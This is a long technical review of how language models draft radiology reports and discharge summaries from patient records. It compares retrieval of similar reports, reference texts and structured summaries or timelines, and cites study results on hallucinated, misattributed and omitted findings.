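Of the 100 test images, 28 had no abnormal finding. For 24 of these, at least one of the three retrieved reports described an abnormality. In one such case, the model correctly reported no abnormality when given only the image. It added a lung lesion when also given similar reports, and six unsupported findings when given mismatched ones. People with healthy lungs are therefore the most exposed to this error, which would likely lead to further scans they don't need.

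Idoko and colleagues blame the image vectors, which they think reflect a patient's anatomy and the way the X-ray was taken more than the presence of disease. The make-up of the pool probably matters too, because any three reports from a mostly abnormal pool are likely to include some disease. If 28% of the pool's studies were normal, as in the test set, three reports drawn at random would all be normal only about 2% of the time. The search did better than chance, retrieving three normal reports for 4 of the 28 normal images (14%). The single closest report was normal for 13 of the 28.

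Discarding retrieved reports with low similarity scores wouldn't have worked as a safeguard here, because nearly every image had a close match. The best match for each image scored between 0.860 and 0.979, with an average of 0.944 where retrieval introduced an unsupported finding and 0.941 where it did not. When Idoko and colleagues divided the studies into four groups by similarity, the rates of retrieval-induced hallucination were 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%, from the least to the most similar group.

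A filter that compared findings worked better, at least on paper. It kept a retrieved report only if enough of its findings matched the patient's, measured as the number of shared findings divided by the number of distinct findings across both reports. With a cut-off of 0.2, the retained reports contained an average of 0.84 unsupported findings per study, down from 2.18, and still covered 60% of the patient's true findings. Keeping only the report with the most similar image left 0.99 unsupported findings and covered 33% of the true ones.

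However, the filter took the patient's findings from the radiologist's report, which a real system would have to produce itself. When Idoko and colleagues instead used a report the model wrote from the image alone, coverage fell to 16%. A separate program trained to detect abnormalities might do better, but they did not test one. They also counted the findings in the retained reports and did not generate new reports from them, so the effect on the finished text is unknown.

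The 76% is a poor guide to how often a specialised radiology system would make this error. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, was not trained specifically for radiology and missed most findings in every condition. A model that interprets X-rays well might depend less on the retrieved text. A pool of 400 studies from 99 patients also offers fewer good matches than a hospital's full archive. The 100 test studies came from only 27 patients, so they provide less information than studies from 100 separate patients would, and the results depend on automatic labels. These limitations cast more doubt on the exact rates than on the copying itself, because a model with a larger archive could still repeat a sentence about another patient's catheter.

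### Retrieving phrases instead of whole reports

A whole report mixes several findings with the patient's history, so a system can't retrieve the useful sentence without the rest. *RA-RRG* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) breaks the reports up before searching. Llama-3.1-70B, instructed to leave out comparisons with earlier images, reduces each past report to short phrases such as "mild cardiomegaly" (a slightly enlarged heart) or "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung). This produced 243,064 different phrases from MIMIC-CXR.

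A second model, trained on X-rays paired with these phrases, generates up to 50 vectors for a new image, each with a probability that it describes something worth reporting. The software keeps those with a probability above 0.4 and looks up the nearest stored phrase for each, so the number of phrases can vary with the image, unlike in top-K retrieval. GPT-4o then turns the phrases into a report.

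Removing comparisons sharply reduced references to earlier X-rays. "Unchanged" implies a comparison with an earlier X-ray, but in this test the system had only one image per report. The word appeared in 73% of reports on 3,858 test images when the system retrieved whole sentences, and in only one report when it used key phrases. "Prior" fell from 24% of reports to 1%. "Increased" still appeared in 19%, but about a third of its uses were in the phrase "increased interstitial marking", a finding that a radiologist can judge from one image.

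The phrases did much less to prevent invented findings. Compared with sentence retrieval, recall on the CheXbert labels rose from 0.557 to 0.599, but precision stayed at 0.49, so about half of the findings in a typical generated report were absent from the radiologist's report. Precision rose slightly, from 0.311 to 0.334, on a stricter measure that also compares anatomical terms and details.

Most of these errors came from the search. Precision across all findings was 0.517 when Park and colleagues joined the retrieved phrases without rewriting them, and 0.519 when GPT-4o wrote the report. GPT-4o received the phrases but not the image, so it could not detect wrong phrases. The paper describes one generated report as accurate and free of hallucinations, but that report describes a clear left lung and a small collection of fluid on the right, whereas the radiologist had reported opacities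 in the left lung and a moderate collection on the right. No radiologist assessed the system's output.

*AR-RRG* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) links retrieval to particular places in the image. A detector draws boxes around suspected abnormalities. During training, its boxes are checked against the parts of the chest where each kind of abnormality can occur. For each box, the software retrieves three phrases that radiologists used to describe similar regions in other patients. A patch of lung should then retrieve descriptions of lung patches, whatever else those patients had.

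The system still gives the model one complete report from another patient, as a template for structure and style. The model could therefore copy findings from that report, as LLaVA-1.5 did with catheters and goitres, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much text it copied. They measured how clinical accuracy changed as they added each component, using 3,403 MIMIC-CXR images and an F1 score pooled over all findings.

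| Components | Pooled F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Detector alone | 0.543 |
| With a template report | 0.548 |
| With phrases for each region | 0.526 |
| With findings inferred from similar patients | 0.582 |
| With image features and further training | 0.630 |

The regional phrases were meant to suppress hallucinations. Used on their own, they made the wording more like a radiologist's but lowered the clinical accuracy score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the style of the retrieved text interfered with the content.

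The next component uses other patients' findings directly as evidence. The software finds the ten most similar past images, and if more than six of the ten patients had a condition, it adds that condition to the list of findings for the new report. Across the test set, this added 1,087 correct findings and 625 false ones. It worked best for common conditions. For fluid around the lungs, it added 422 correct findings and 186 false ones. For consolidation, a sign of pneumonia, it added 11 correct and 33 false, and for lung lesions, which include nodules like Mrs Hale's, it added 8 correct and 16 false.

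The gain in F1 is real, and a radiologist who checks every suggestion might welcome the extra 1,087. But a reader of the finished report can't tell which findings came from the patient's own image and which came from a vote among ten other patients. Showing the inferred findings separately, as things to look for, would be safer.

Similar reports may be less risky when the model already has a written description of the patient's image and only needs to draw the conclusion. In *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions*, Sorin, Collins and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-70B write the impression section for 599 CT scans of the lung arteries from the findings section. Examples retrieved from 11,399 other reports brought the wording closer to the original impressions. But Sorin and colleagues scored the results by text similarity, which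 is a weak test of accuracy. Park and colleagues show that on ROUGE-L, one of the measures used, a report with "Bilateral pleural effusions are not present" scores 0.92 out of 1 when the correct sentence says that they are present.

### Guidelines and papers as background knowledge

Medical reference texts don't introduce another patient's details, such as a catheter, into the report, and hospitals can choose the collection with care. The texts can still mislead the model if the search returns the wrong passages. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, for which 18 medical experts checked each stage of the process. The revised paper reports 80,482 individual judgments.

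The test used 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the American medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each with and without retrieval from a mixed collection of medical texts. Kim, Sohn and colleagues listed 1,924 essential facts from experts' answers, an average of nearly ten per question. The experts could then check whether each fact was in the retrieved passages, whether the model cited a passage containing it, and whether the fact appeared in the model's answer.

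Much of the loss occurred during the search. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages contained an essential fact, and for 31% of questions none did. Together, the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the essential facts. Coverage was 53.6% for the patients' questions and 27.8% for the exam-style ones, which describe a case and require the reader to work out the diagnosis. Evidence that distinguishes two diagnoses may share few words or topics with the case description, so a similarity search tends to miss it. A patient's chart poses a similar difficulty when it describes symptoms without naming their cause.

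The models then chose poorly from the passages they received. Only 41.3% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant, and 43.0% of those that Llama cited. Of the relevant passages available, GPT-4o cited 48.5% and Llama 27.4%. Some references, 11.1% of GPT-4o's and 34.5% of Llama's, did not come from the retrieved passages. The researchers checked a sample of these references from Llama and could not confirm the existence of 77.2% of them.

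Retrieval made the answers slightly worse overall. The share of GPT-4o's answers that experts judged factual fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of essential facts in the answers dropped by 0.3 percentage points for GPT-4o and 5.3 for Llama. The experts agreed only moderately on what was factual, so the one-point change for Llama is weak evidence of a decline.

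Llama apparently left out facts it would otherwise have mentioned because the retrieved passages didn't contain them, which matters for clinical reports too. When the passages lacked an essential fact, Llama included it less often than it did without retrieval (39.4% against 46.7%). When the passages contained the fact and Llama cited them, it included the fact more often than without retrieval (57.1% against 51.9%). Irrelevant passages also introduced errors. GPT-4o gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen because a study in its passages had used that dose, although the study had not examined safety. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama used some retrieved text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy.

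Kim, Sohn and colleagues then tried two remedies. The model first reasoned about the case and searched using both that reasoning and the question, and a filter trained on the experts' judgments removed passages that looked irrelevant. On 1,278 published clinical cases, ordinary retrieval lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 0.3 points, while retrieval with both remedies raised it by 5.0. For GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy by 5.0 points and retrieval with both remedies lowered it by 1.0, although the smaller drop could be due to chance.

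The remedies can still retrieve the wrong evidence. In a child's case, the model's initial reasoning favoured parvovirus, so the search focused on parvovirus and missed the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis. In a sample that experts reviewed, 36.3% of the passages cited with the improved method were still irrelevant.

Across the nine models, those that did better without retrieval generally gained less from it, probably because strong models already know most of what common medical texts contain, so the passages add little and can still distract. This weakens the case for giving general reference text to a current model. As Kim, Sohn and colleagues point out, the argument doesn't apply in the same way to retrieving from the patient's chart, because no model learned Mrs Hale's kidney results in training.

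Retrieval from a narrow, carefully chosen collection can do better. In *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.2 11B on 100 invented questions about iodinated contrast, the dye that makes organs and vessels visible on a CT scan. A hospital can run this model on its own computers without sending patient data to an outside company. A radiologist found hallucinations in 8% of the model's answers without retrieval and in none when it received relevant passages from guideline-based texts.

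Retrieval corrected some important errors. Without retrieval, the model gave a total dose of 5–10 ml for a three-year-old weighing 15 kg. With retrieval, it gave 22.5–30 ml, calculated from the child's weight. It also stopped listing nephrogenic systemic fibrosis, a skin and organ disease linked to the gadolinium contrast used in MRI, as a risk of iodinated contrast. The radiologist judged 54% of answers markedly better with retrieval and another 33% slightly better.

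Retrieval helped by bringing a small model closer to larger ones. Three commercial models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, did not hallucinate on the same questions without retrieval, and the radiologist ranked all three above the small model even when it had its guidelines. The questions were also tidier than real consultations, and finding no hallucinations in 100 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Still, the improvement is a good reason for a hospital that can't send records outside to use retrieval.

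Retrieval has mostly improved exam results as well. In *Feasibility of retrieval-augmented generation for large language models with Japanese input*, retrieving passages from 32 Japanese textbooks and guidelines raised ChatGPT-4o's score on a medical physics exam from 77.0% to 84.6%. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* reports gains from repeated searches of Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site. But *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on preventive antibiotics in which retrieval made two of three commercial models less accurate and left the third about the same.

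None of these tests involved writing a report about a patient. A correct exam answer shows that the model used the reference text well, but a discharge summary mostly needs facts about the patient, which no textbook contains. Reference text is most clearly useful for the parts of a report that give general advice or explain a term. The prompt should keep reference text separate from the patient's record, so that the model doesn't report a guideline's recommendation as something that happened to the patient.

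### Real sources about the wrong drug or disease

Suppose a model is drafting advice about apixaban, the blood thinner Mrs Hale's clinic prescribed, and the search returns a trial of rivaroxaban, another blood thinner. The model writes that apixaban reduced strokes by the amount reported in the trial and cites the paper. The paper exists and reports that number, but for a different drug.

Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) named and measured this error in *Deceptive Grounding*. An ordinary check of whether a retrieved document supports each claim can miss the error if it matches the result without confirming which drug the result belongs to. In the hardest conditions of a test designed to provoke the error, its rate ranged from 8% to 87% of answers across 13 models. Extra medical training didn't protect the models, and those with it had rates as high as 86.7%.

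The rates in normal use were lower but not negligible. In a working retrieval system that Caruzzo and colleagues examined, the fault affected 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairings. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs. This is a problem because a model's own knowledge is most likely to be out of date for new drugs, so retrieval should be most useful for them. The rate may be higher because there are fewer documents about a new drug, so the search fills the remaining places with documents about related drugs.

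When Caruzzo and colleagues removed the misleading drug-specific clinical evidence from the documents, the models stopped attributing results to the wrong drug but still weren't reliable. In all the remaining failures, they made something up when they should have abstained.

*Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) found a related pattern when three small models answered questions about which diseases a drug treats and which rule out its use. When the retrieved passage named the disease in the correct answer, accuracy rose by 11.1 points on treatment questions and 14.2 points on contraindication questions. When the passage was irrelevant, the models more often replied that they didn't have enough information. But when it named only the broader family of diseases, they abstained less and often chose a related disease instead. A nearly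 correct passage can therefore be more dangerous than a plainly irrelevant one, and similarity search is good at finding such passages.

A source can mislead even when it concerns the right drug or disease. In *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) analysed answers to patients' questions about disputed diagnoses and the safety of procedures. They found that systems took accurate facts out of context and left out other relevant sources, which could give patients a different impression than reading the original would.

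In both the copied catheter case from the X-ray study and the misattributed drug trial, the model repeated genuine text accurately but attributed it to the wrong patient or drug. A check that accepts any retrieved document as support will miss this kind of error. A system that mixes the patient's notes with other patients' reports or reference passages therefore needs to label every passage with whom or what it concerns, and to accept only the patient's own record as support for a statement about the patient.

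## Writing a structured summary before the report

A system can also organize the patient's facts into a structured summary before it writes the report. Each entry can link to the document, date and passage it came from, so that a doctor can check it without searching the chart.

### Forms of summary

In the simplest form, a model writes a short summary of each note separately, and software joins the summaries in date order. This shortens the input but does little to organize it. If five notes mention a patient's pneumonia, all five summaries may mention it too.

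When a summary has fixed fields, its designers choose the headings in advance, such as "medicines stopped", and a model fills them in. The diagnostic system in *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) has fields for the main story, timeline, demographics, findings that are present, findings that are absent, test results and other information. Every later step treats these fields as the only source of truth about the patient, which makes it less likely to add things that the record doesn't contain. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes similar fields for heart failure. GPT-4o fills them in and gives the type and date of the source note beside each entry.

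A timeline lists events by date. A problem list groups facts by condition, so Mrs Hale's worsening kidney tests and the decision to stop ramipril would both appear under "kidney injury". The list might omit her nodule if nobody had yet called it a problem. A graph like MediGRAF's could link ramipril to the kidney injury that led doctors to stop the drug.

### One record in two forms

With dates added, Mrs Hale's hospital record could fill a set of fixed fields like this.

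| Field | Entry | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main diagnosis | Pneumonia | Admission note, 2 March, "Impression" |
| Medicines on admission | Ramipril | Admission note, 2 March, "Medicines" |
| Medicines stopped | Ramipril, because of worsening kidney tests | Ward-round note, 4 March, "Plan" |
| Findings that need follow-up | Small lung nodule, repeat scan in three months | Chest scan report, 2 March, "Conclusion" |
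| Blood thinners | None recorded | No mention in hospital notes, 2 to 6 March |
| Follow-up appointments | None recorded | No mention in hospital notes, 2 to 6 March |

The same record as a timeline would look like this.

| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 March | Admission with pneumonia | Admission note, 2 March, "Impression" |
| 2 March | Ramipril on the list of regular medicines | Admission note, 2 March, "Medicines" |
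| 2 March | Small lung nodule, with advice to repeat the scan in three months | Chest scan report, 2 March, "Conclusion" |
| 4 March | Kidney tests worse than on admission | Laboratory result, 4 March, creatinine |
| 4 March | Doctors stop ramipril | Ward-round note, 4 March, "Plan" |
| 6 March | Discharge home | Nursing note, 6 March, "Discharge" |

The fixed fields make gaps visible. Mrs Hale takes apixaban, but the entry beside blood thinners is "None recorded", which might prompt a doctor to ask her about them. The source column shows that the search covered only the hospital's own notes.

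The timeline makes the order of events clear. Ramipril is on the admission list and doctors stop it two days later, so it should not be among the medicines to continue. But a timeline has no empty row for an appointment that nobody made or a drug that nobody recorded, so it does not show those gaps. A system can use both forms together.

### The cost of a second stage

Each stage of writing can lose facts. Suppose the summary keeps 95% of the facts that the report needs, and the report keeps 95% of those. The report then contains about 90% of the needed facts (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025). Writing in two stages therefore retains more facts only if writing the report directly from the record keeps less than about 90%. A third stage at the same rate would lower the share to about 86%.

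A single pass may well keep less of the information in a long record, as happened in the tests on long charts by Cahoon and colleagues. But a good model may keep nearly everything from one page of notes, in which case writing a structured summary first would add little.

The 95% rate can also change. A model that only looks for stopped medicines may miss fewer of them than one that is also composing a narrative. The writing model then has less text to read, so it may overlook less. If these effects raised both rates to 98%, the report would keep about 96% of the facts.

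Errors also carry over from one stage to the next. If the first stage wrongly lists ramipril as a current medicine, the writing model has nothing to correct it with. Checking the report against the summary would not reveal the error, because the two agree. Only checking against the original notes would, and provenance makes that much quicker.

### Condensing each note first

*Summarize-then-Prompt* (2025) compares drafts written with and without this extra stage. The researchers randomly chose 50 hospital stays from a large hospital system and had a model write the hospital course for each stay twice, once from all the notes joined together and once from a short summary of each note. Three attending physicians rated the drafts on a five-point scale.

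| Rating | Full notes | Note summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.01 | 4.28 |
| Correctness | 4.17 | 4.37 |

Both differences were statistically significant, and the drafts were about equally concise. But the improvement was modest, and an average rating doesn't measure how many facts the drafts gained or how important those facts were.

In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026) asked senior physicians to choose, for each of 30 Stanford patients, three facts that a discharge summary must not omit, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up. A panel of ten AI models judged whether each draft contained those facts. The panel's majority verdicts agreed closely with those of seven physicians.

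In their workflow, the model drafts the summary from the admission note and the last progress note, then revises it with each remaining progress note in date order. It tags each new statement with the note it came from, and a final step checks for unsupported claims. GPT-4o's drafts contained 48% of the 90 facts when it wrote from all the notes at once, and 65% with the workflow. The workflow also improved the results of every other model tested, but it cost more and took longer.

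The single pass kept so few of the chosen facts that extra stages had plenty of room to improve on it. The final check may have contributed to the improvement, so it isn't clear how much came from working note by note. About a third of the facts were still missing. Some may never have been in the notes, because the physicians chose them from the finished discharge summary, where doctors often add information from other sources.

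The workflow did not prevent distortion either. Across the models and both methods, between 10% and 25% of the checks found a contradiction. One draft described a switch from fondaparinux to apixaban, both blood thinners, as if the patient had just started apixaban. A doctor reading it later would not know that the patient had already been taking a blood thinner, or that there was a reason to change it.

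By contrast, writing in stages introduced errors in the early attempts by Asgari and colleagues and at NYU Langone. Asgari and colleagues worked from short transcripts, which a model can handle in one pass. The NYU tool condensed long records, but it used an older model and an extra layer of summaries.

### Filling fixed fields

In *LCDS*, Yuan, Rui and colleagues (2025) combine fixed fields with rules about where each fact should come from. They divided discharge summaries into six fields, such as discharge diagnosis and medication advice. They compared 500 past records with the doctors' summaries and made a table of the documents that usually supply each field. For a new patient, the software takes the text for each field from its most common source, or from the next most common if that one is missing. Further rules determine whether the model should copy the text, summarize it, judge it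 against a clinical standard, draw an inference or apply medical guidance. GPT-4o then links each sentence of the finished summary to its source.

Medical experts rated summaries for 150 patients from 15 departments on a 100-point scale. GPT-4o scored 31.41 when it was only told to reason step by step, and 52.57 with LCDS. A much smaller model, which Yuan and colleagues had trained on discharge summaries, scored 79.45 with LCDS. They did not report that model's score without LCDS, so its training may account for much of the result.

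Yuan and colleagues also conclude that LCDS significantly reduces hallucinations, but they did not count them. The expert score combines accuracy with completeness, standard format and practicality, so a better layout could raise the score even if accuracy stayed the same.

The rule for missing documents can also cause errors. Suppose medication advice comes most often from the discharge prescription and next most often from the admission medicine list. If Mrs Hale's prescription were missing, the software would use the admission list and tell her to continue ramipril. Applying medical guidance may also add advice that no doctor gave this patient.

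More structure doesn't always produce a better summary. *DistillNote* (Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) summarized 64,734 American hospital admission notes in three ways. The "one-step" summary came from a single prompt. For the "structured" summary, a model answered four prompts, on the main complaint, medical history, examination findings, and social and family background. The model then condensed those answers into a shorter "distilled" summary.

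An AI model, Phi-4, graded the summaries from 1 to 5. The one-step summaries had the highest overall score (3.93) and the structured ones the lowest (3.73). The distilled summaries scored best for avoiding invented content, perhaps partly because they were up to 79% shorter than the notes and contained fewer statements that could be wrong. Two clinicians who compared summaries of 18 notes tended to find the one-step versions more relevant, but none of their preferences was statistically significant.

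The choice of headings also affects which details are kept. The admission notes include medicines and allergies, but neither has its own prompt in the structured version, so they are kept only if the model includes them under another heading.

Oss Boll and colleagues also trained models to predict heart failure from the summaries. With OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, structured summaries scored higher than full notes for ranking patients by risk (0.576 against 0.472), but had a lower F1 score for classifying them (0.679 against 0.770). These results are weak evidence about report writing, because a summary can preserve the signs of heart failure and still leave out a lung nodule.

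In radiology, *S-RRG-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model should produce structured data before sentences. Its model takes a chest X-ray and generates JSON, a text format with labelled fields, giving the name, probability, severity and location of each abnormality. A fixed template then turns each entry into a sentence. Since the template only rearranges the fields, all the errors come from the model's JSON.

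Li and colleagues compared generating JSON first with training a model to write the same sentences directly. Generating JSON first scored slightly higher on two measures of overlapping words, BLEU-1 (0.575 against 0.544) and METEOR (0.300 against 0.297), but lower on a third, ROUGE (0.521 against 0.540). Li and colleagues conclude that generating JSON first makes reports more accurate and complete. The mixed scores don't support that conclusion well, particularly as the reference sentences came from the same template and not from the radiologists' original reports. Li and colleagues measured correct diagnoses separately but did not report the results for this comparison.

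### Building a timeline

A single scan report may describe a nodule as "stable" without describing the earlier scans. *RadTimeline* (Zhou, Yetisgen and Ostendorf, 2026) collects such findings in a table with a row for each finding and a column for each scan, so that a doctor can follow one nodule over several years.

The method has three steps. A model extracts the lung findings from each report. It then uses all the reports to list a name for each distinct finding, such as "right upper lobe ground glass nodule". Finally, it gives each dated finding one of those names. Zhou and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o on 65 reports from ten patients.

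Extraction missed only 3–6% of the findings, but 15–40% of the extracted items were unnecessary. Naming was weaker because the lists lacked 13–30% of the names in the reference timelines. In the assignment step, GPT-4o's best grouping scored 84 out of 100 for agreement with the two human annotators, who scored 82 for agreement with each other. Without a list of names to choose from, the score fell to about 70.

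These figures probably overstate how well the complete process works. Annotators made the reference timelines by correcting Llama's own output, so the timelines may lack findings that both Llama and the annotators missed. The grouping test also used the corrected findings, so its scores don't include extraction errors.

The system removes statements that something is absent, such as "no new nodules", to keep the table short. So if a later scan showed that Mrs Hale's nodule had disappeared, its row might end, just as it would if the radiologist had not mentioned the nodule.

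Zhou and colleagues produce only a timeline. In *CliniCIRCA*, Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) also write a summary from their timeline, without going back to the source. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract events from 52 discharge summaries of patients with psychiatric diagnoses, date each event, and mark the date as exact, approximate, before admission or impossible to determine.

The timelines contained 15,891 events, and a review with two psychiatric clinicians found errors in 629 of them (3.96%), or about 12 per patient. Gemini then wrote 52 summaries from the corrected timelines, and reviewers confirmed 39 errors in them, all from the writing stage. Without the corrections, some of the timeline errors would probably have reached the summaries too.

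The task was also easier than summarizing a full chart. The sources were finished discharge summaries averaging 1,774 words, and the timelines contained about one event for every six words, so the first stage required little selection.

Dating the events was harder than finding them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which graded the timelines, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 5.00 out of 5 for completeness and 4.83 for dates. MedGemma 27B, a model with medical training, scored 4.98 for completeness but only 2.67 for dates. A wrong date can reverse the meaning of a timeline. If the decision to stop ramipril were wrongly dated before the admission, the admission list would make it look as if Mrs Hale had started taking it again.

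### Copying sentences with the help of graphs

*Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (Landes, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that copies sentences from the notes into the discharge summary instead of rewriting them. The software links each copied sentence to its source.

To learn which sentences to copy, the software turns each sentence into an Abstract Meaning Representation, a graph of its concepts and the relations between them. It joins the graphs of a past patient's notes and compares them with the graph of the doctor-written discharge summary. The comparison can match sentences even when their wording differs. A small neural network learns from these matches to assign each sentence in a new patient's notes to a section of the summary, or to discard it.

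A clinical informatics fellow and a fourth-year medical student rated 133 of these summaries from 1 to 5. The summaries averaged 5 for correctness but 1 for both completeness and rater preference. Five summaries from another hospital scored 1.6 for completeness. The omissions probably have much to do with the training data described in *Abstract Meaning Representation for Hospital Discharge Summarization* (2025), an earlier version of the work. For 86% of the training sentences, the correct choice was to discard them.

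In one published example, a stroke patient left hospital before a doctor could examine him. The generated summary has only two sections, and neither is for the discharge diagnosis or follow-up. It puts "Cardiology consulted" under "Physical examination".

Copying protects against invented text, but a copied sentence can still be wrong in the new document. "Takes ramipril daily", copied exactly from Mrs Hale's admission note, would be inaccurate in her discharge summary.

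The graphs are another possible source of error. Landes and colleagues tried three programs for turning sentences into graphs, and reviewers judged the output of two inadequate for clinical text. A wrong graph can lead to a wrong match, which trains the network to choose the wrong sentences.

### Histories for imaging requests

A condensed history can also give missing context to a radiologist, who may know little about the patient beyond the imaging request. Suppose Mrs Hale has her repeat scan at another hospital and the request contains only the word "cough". The radiologist would not know that the scan's main purpose was to check the nodule. A model with access to her notes could add this to the request.

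Serapio, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologically Relevant Clinical History Summarization with Large Language Models*, tested clinical histories written by language models on 241 examinations from UCSF. Twenty radiologists compared these histories with ones written by the referring clinicians and by radiologists. They rated the histories from the best commercial model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the best open model, Qwen 2.5-7B, as more comprehensive and factual than the referring clinicians' histories.

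Claude's histories received the top mark for factuality in 68% of ratings and for comprehensiveness in 37%. The figures for Qwen were 60% and 28%. Radiologists ranked Claude's version first overall in 44% of ratings, more often than any other. This is good evidence that models can improve on the usual request, which is easy to do because those requests are often incomplete. Comprehensiveness influenced the rankings most, so a fuller history with a small error might rank above a short, correct one.

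Karan Jani and colleagues used fixed fields to write histories for radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Zero-shot LLM pipeline could improve imaging workflows* (June 2026). Twenty radiologists chose ten items that a cancer history should cover. Database filters retrieved the relevant text for 50 patients with chest cancers, and three OpenAI models filled in the fields.

| Model | Accuracy | Completeness | Cost per summary | Time per summary |
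| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.3% | 62% | $0.004 | 12.7 seconds |
| o3-mini | 97.3% | 66.7% | $0.154 | 404 seconds |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.9% | 95.5% | $0.030 | 221 seconds |

The choice of model affected completeness far more than accuracy. GPT-4o mini's histories were mostly correct but lacked more than a third of the expected information. A radiologist would have trouble noticing the omissions, because each statement in the history could be true. o3-mini cost five times as much as GPT-5-mini but left out much more information.

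The 95.5% probably overstates how complete GPT-5-mini's histories were. Jani and colleagues based the reference for completeness on GPT-5-mini's own output, so a fact that it overlooked might not count as missing. They also checked the summaries against the retrieved text rather than the full record. If the filters retrieved only 80% of the relevant facts and the model kept 95.5% of those, the history would contain about 76% of all the relevant facts but still score 95.5%.

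In an editorial published with the study, Bahram Mohajer and Christian Terwiesch call for tests on fragmented records, where the filters are more likely to miss something. They also want future studies to measure how long radiologists take when the time spent verifying the history is included. Two radiology residents needed about 240 seconds to write a history by hand, so checking every field could take up much of the time saved.

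### Errors in the first stage

*Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues, October 2026) gives a detailed count of the errors a model makes when it fills in fields. An open model, gpt-oss-120B, chose among 150 templates for German radiology reports and copied the content of each report into the template's fields. Where a report had nothing for a field, the model was to enter "not mentioned".

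Five radiology residents checked 920 X-ray and CT reports field by field against the originals. They left 88.7% of the 24,638 fields unchanged and edited about three fields per report. Unsupported content appeared in 1.0% of the X-ray reports and 1.5% of the CT reports.

A radiologist then classified the main error in the 50 X-ray and 50 CT reports that differed most from their corrected versions.

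| Main error | X-ray reports | CT reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete transcription | 31 | 32 |
| Wrong or misplaced transcription | 16 | 13 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 3 |
| Not classified | 2 | 2 |

Omission was therefore the main problem, even though the task was only to fill in a form from one short report. The median X-ray report had 92 words and the median CT report had 177. Summarizing a whole hospital stay requires many more decisions about what to leave out.

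The residents also corrected only the reports whose template they considered suitable. In a separate test on 914 reports, the model chose the best template for 83% of reports about one body region but only 30% of those about several. Puttkammer and colleagues explain that each template centres on one main disease, so a patient with several diseases has no single correct template. Mrs Hale's scan could cause this problem, because a template for pneumonia might have no field for a nodule.

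Puttkammer and colleagues argue that omissions are easier to deal with than hallucinations, because an omission shows up as an empty field. But the model enters "not mentioned" whether the fact is missing from the source or the model overlooked it. In Mrs Hale's summary, "not mentioned" would be correct for follow-up appointments but a serious error for the nodule. A person or a program needs to search the original notes again before the writing model treats an empty field as evidence that the fact is absent from them.

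## Full record, retrieved passages and summaries compared on the same cases

A few experiments keep the cases fixed and change only whether the model reads the full record, retrieved passages or a summary. In nearly all of them, the model answers questions about the record, since an answer such as "1.9 mg/dL" is far easier to mark than a discharge summary.

### Eight versions of the same history

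*ClinTraceBench* (Wang, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) makes the widest comparison. It drew 400 patients with at least two admissions each from MIMIC-IV, the American hospital data also used in MediGRAF. The four target conditions were diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic kidney disease and coronary artery disease. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each patient's coded entries, such as test results and prescriptions, into a conversation with a clinician spanning all the visits. Fifteen patients' conversations failed automatic checks, leaving 385 patients and 6,271 questions.

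Four models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) each answered every question eight times, each time from a different version of the history. For retrieval, the software supplied the five visits whose vectors were closest to the question's. The timeline was a table of the data from each visit. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the summary, a 500-token text covering the whole history. Mem0 and A-Mem, two general-purpose memory systems for AI agents, extract short facts or notes from a history once and then look up the relevant ones for each question.

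| What the model read | Average input per question (DeepSeek-V3) | Correct answers across the four models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 80 tokens | 8–33% |
| Latest visit | 850 tokens | 42–47% |
| Summary | 750 tokens | 46–49.5% |
| A-Mem notes | 1,900 tokens | 51–55% |
| Mem0 facts | 1,000 tokens | 52–56% |
| Structured timeline | 5,500 tokens | 58–60% |
| Five retrieved visits | 3,200 tokens | 60–70% |
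| Full history | 5,900 tokens | 63–71% |

The full history performed best with every model, but the histories were short. The average input was 5,900 tokens, about a seventeenth of what the median emergency patient in Wisconsin had on file, and more than half of the conversations would fit entirely within Epic's 24,000-character limit.

Retrieval was also easy on these cases. The median patient had ten visits, so the five retrieved visits were often half the history, and they included the right one for 93% of answerable questions. The timeline was only 7% shorter than the full conversation, so its score mostly reflects the change of format. Only the summary, the latest visit and the two memory systems shortened the history much, and accuracy fell a lot with all four.

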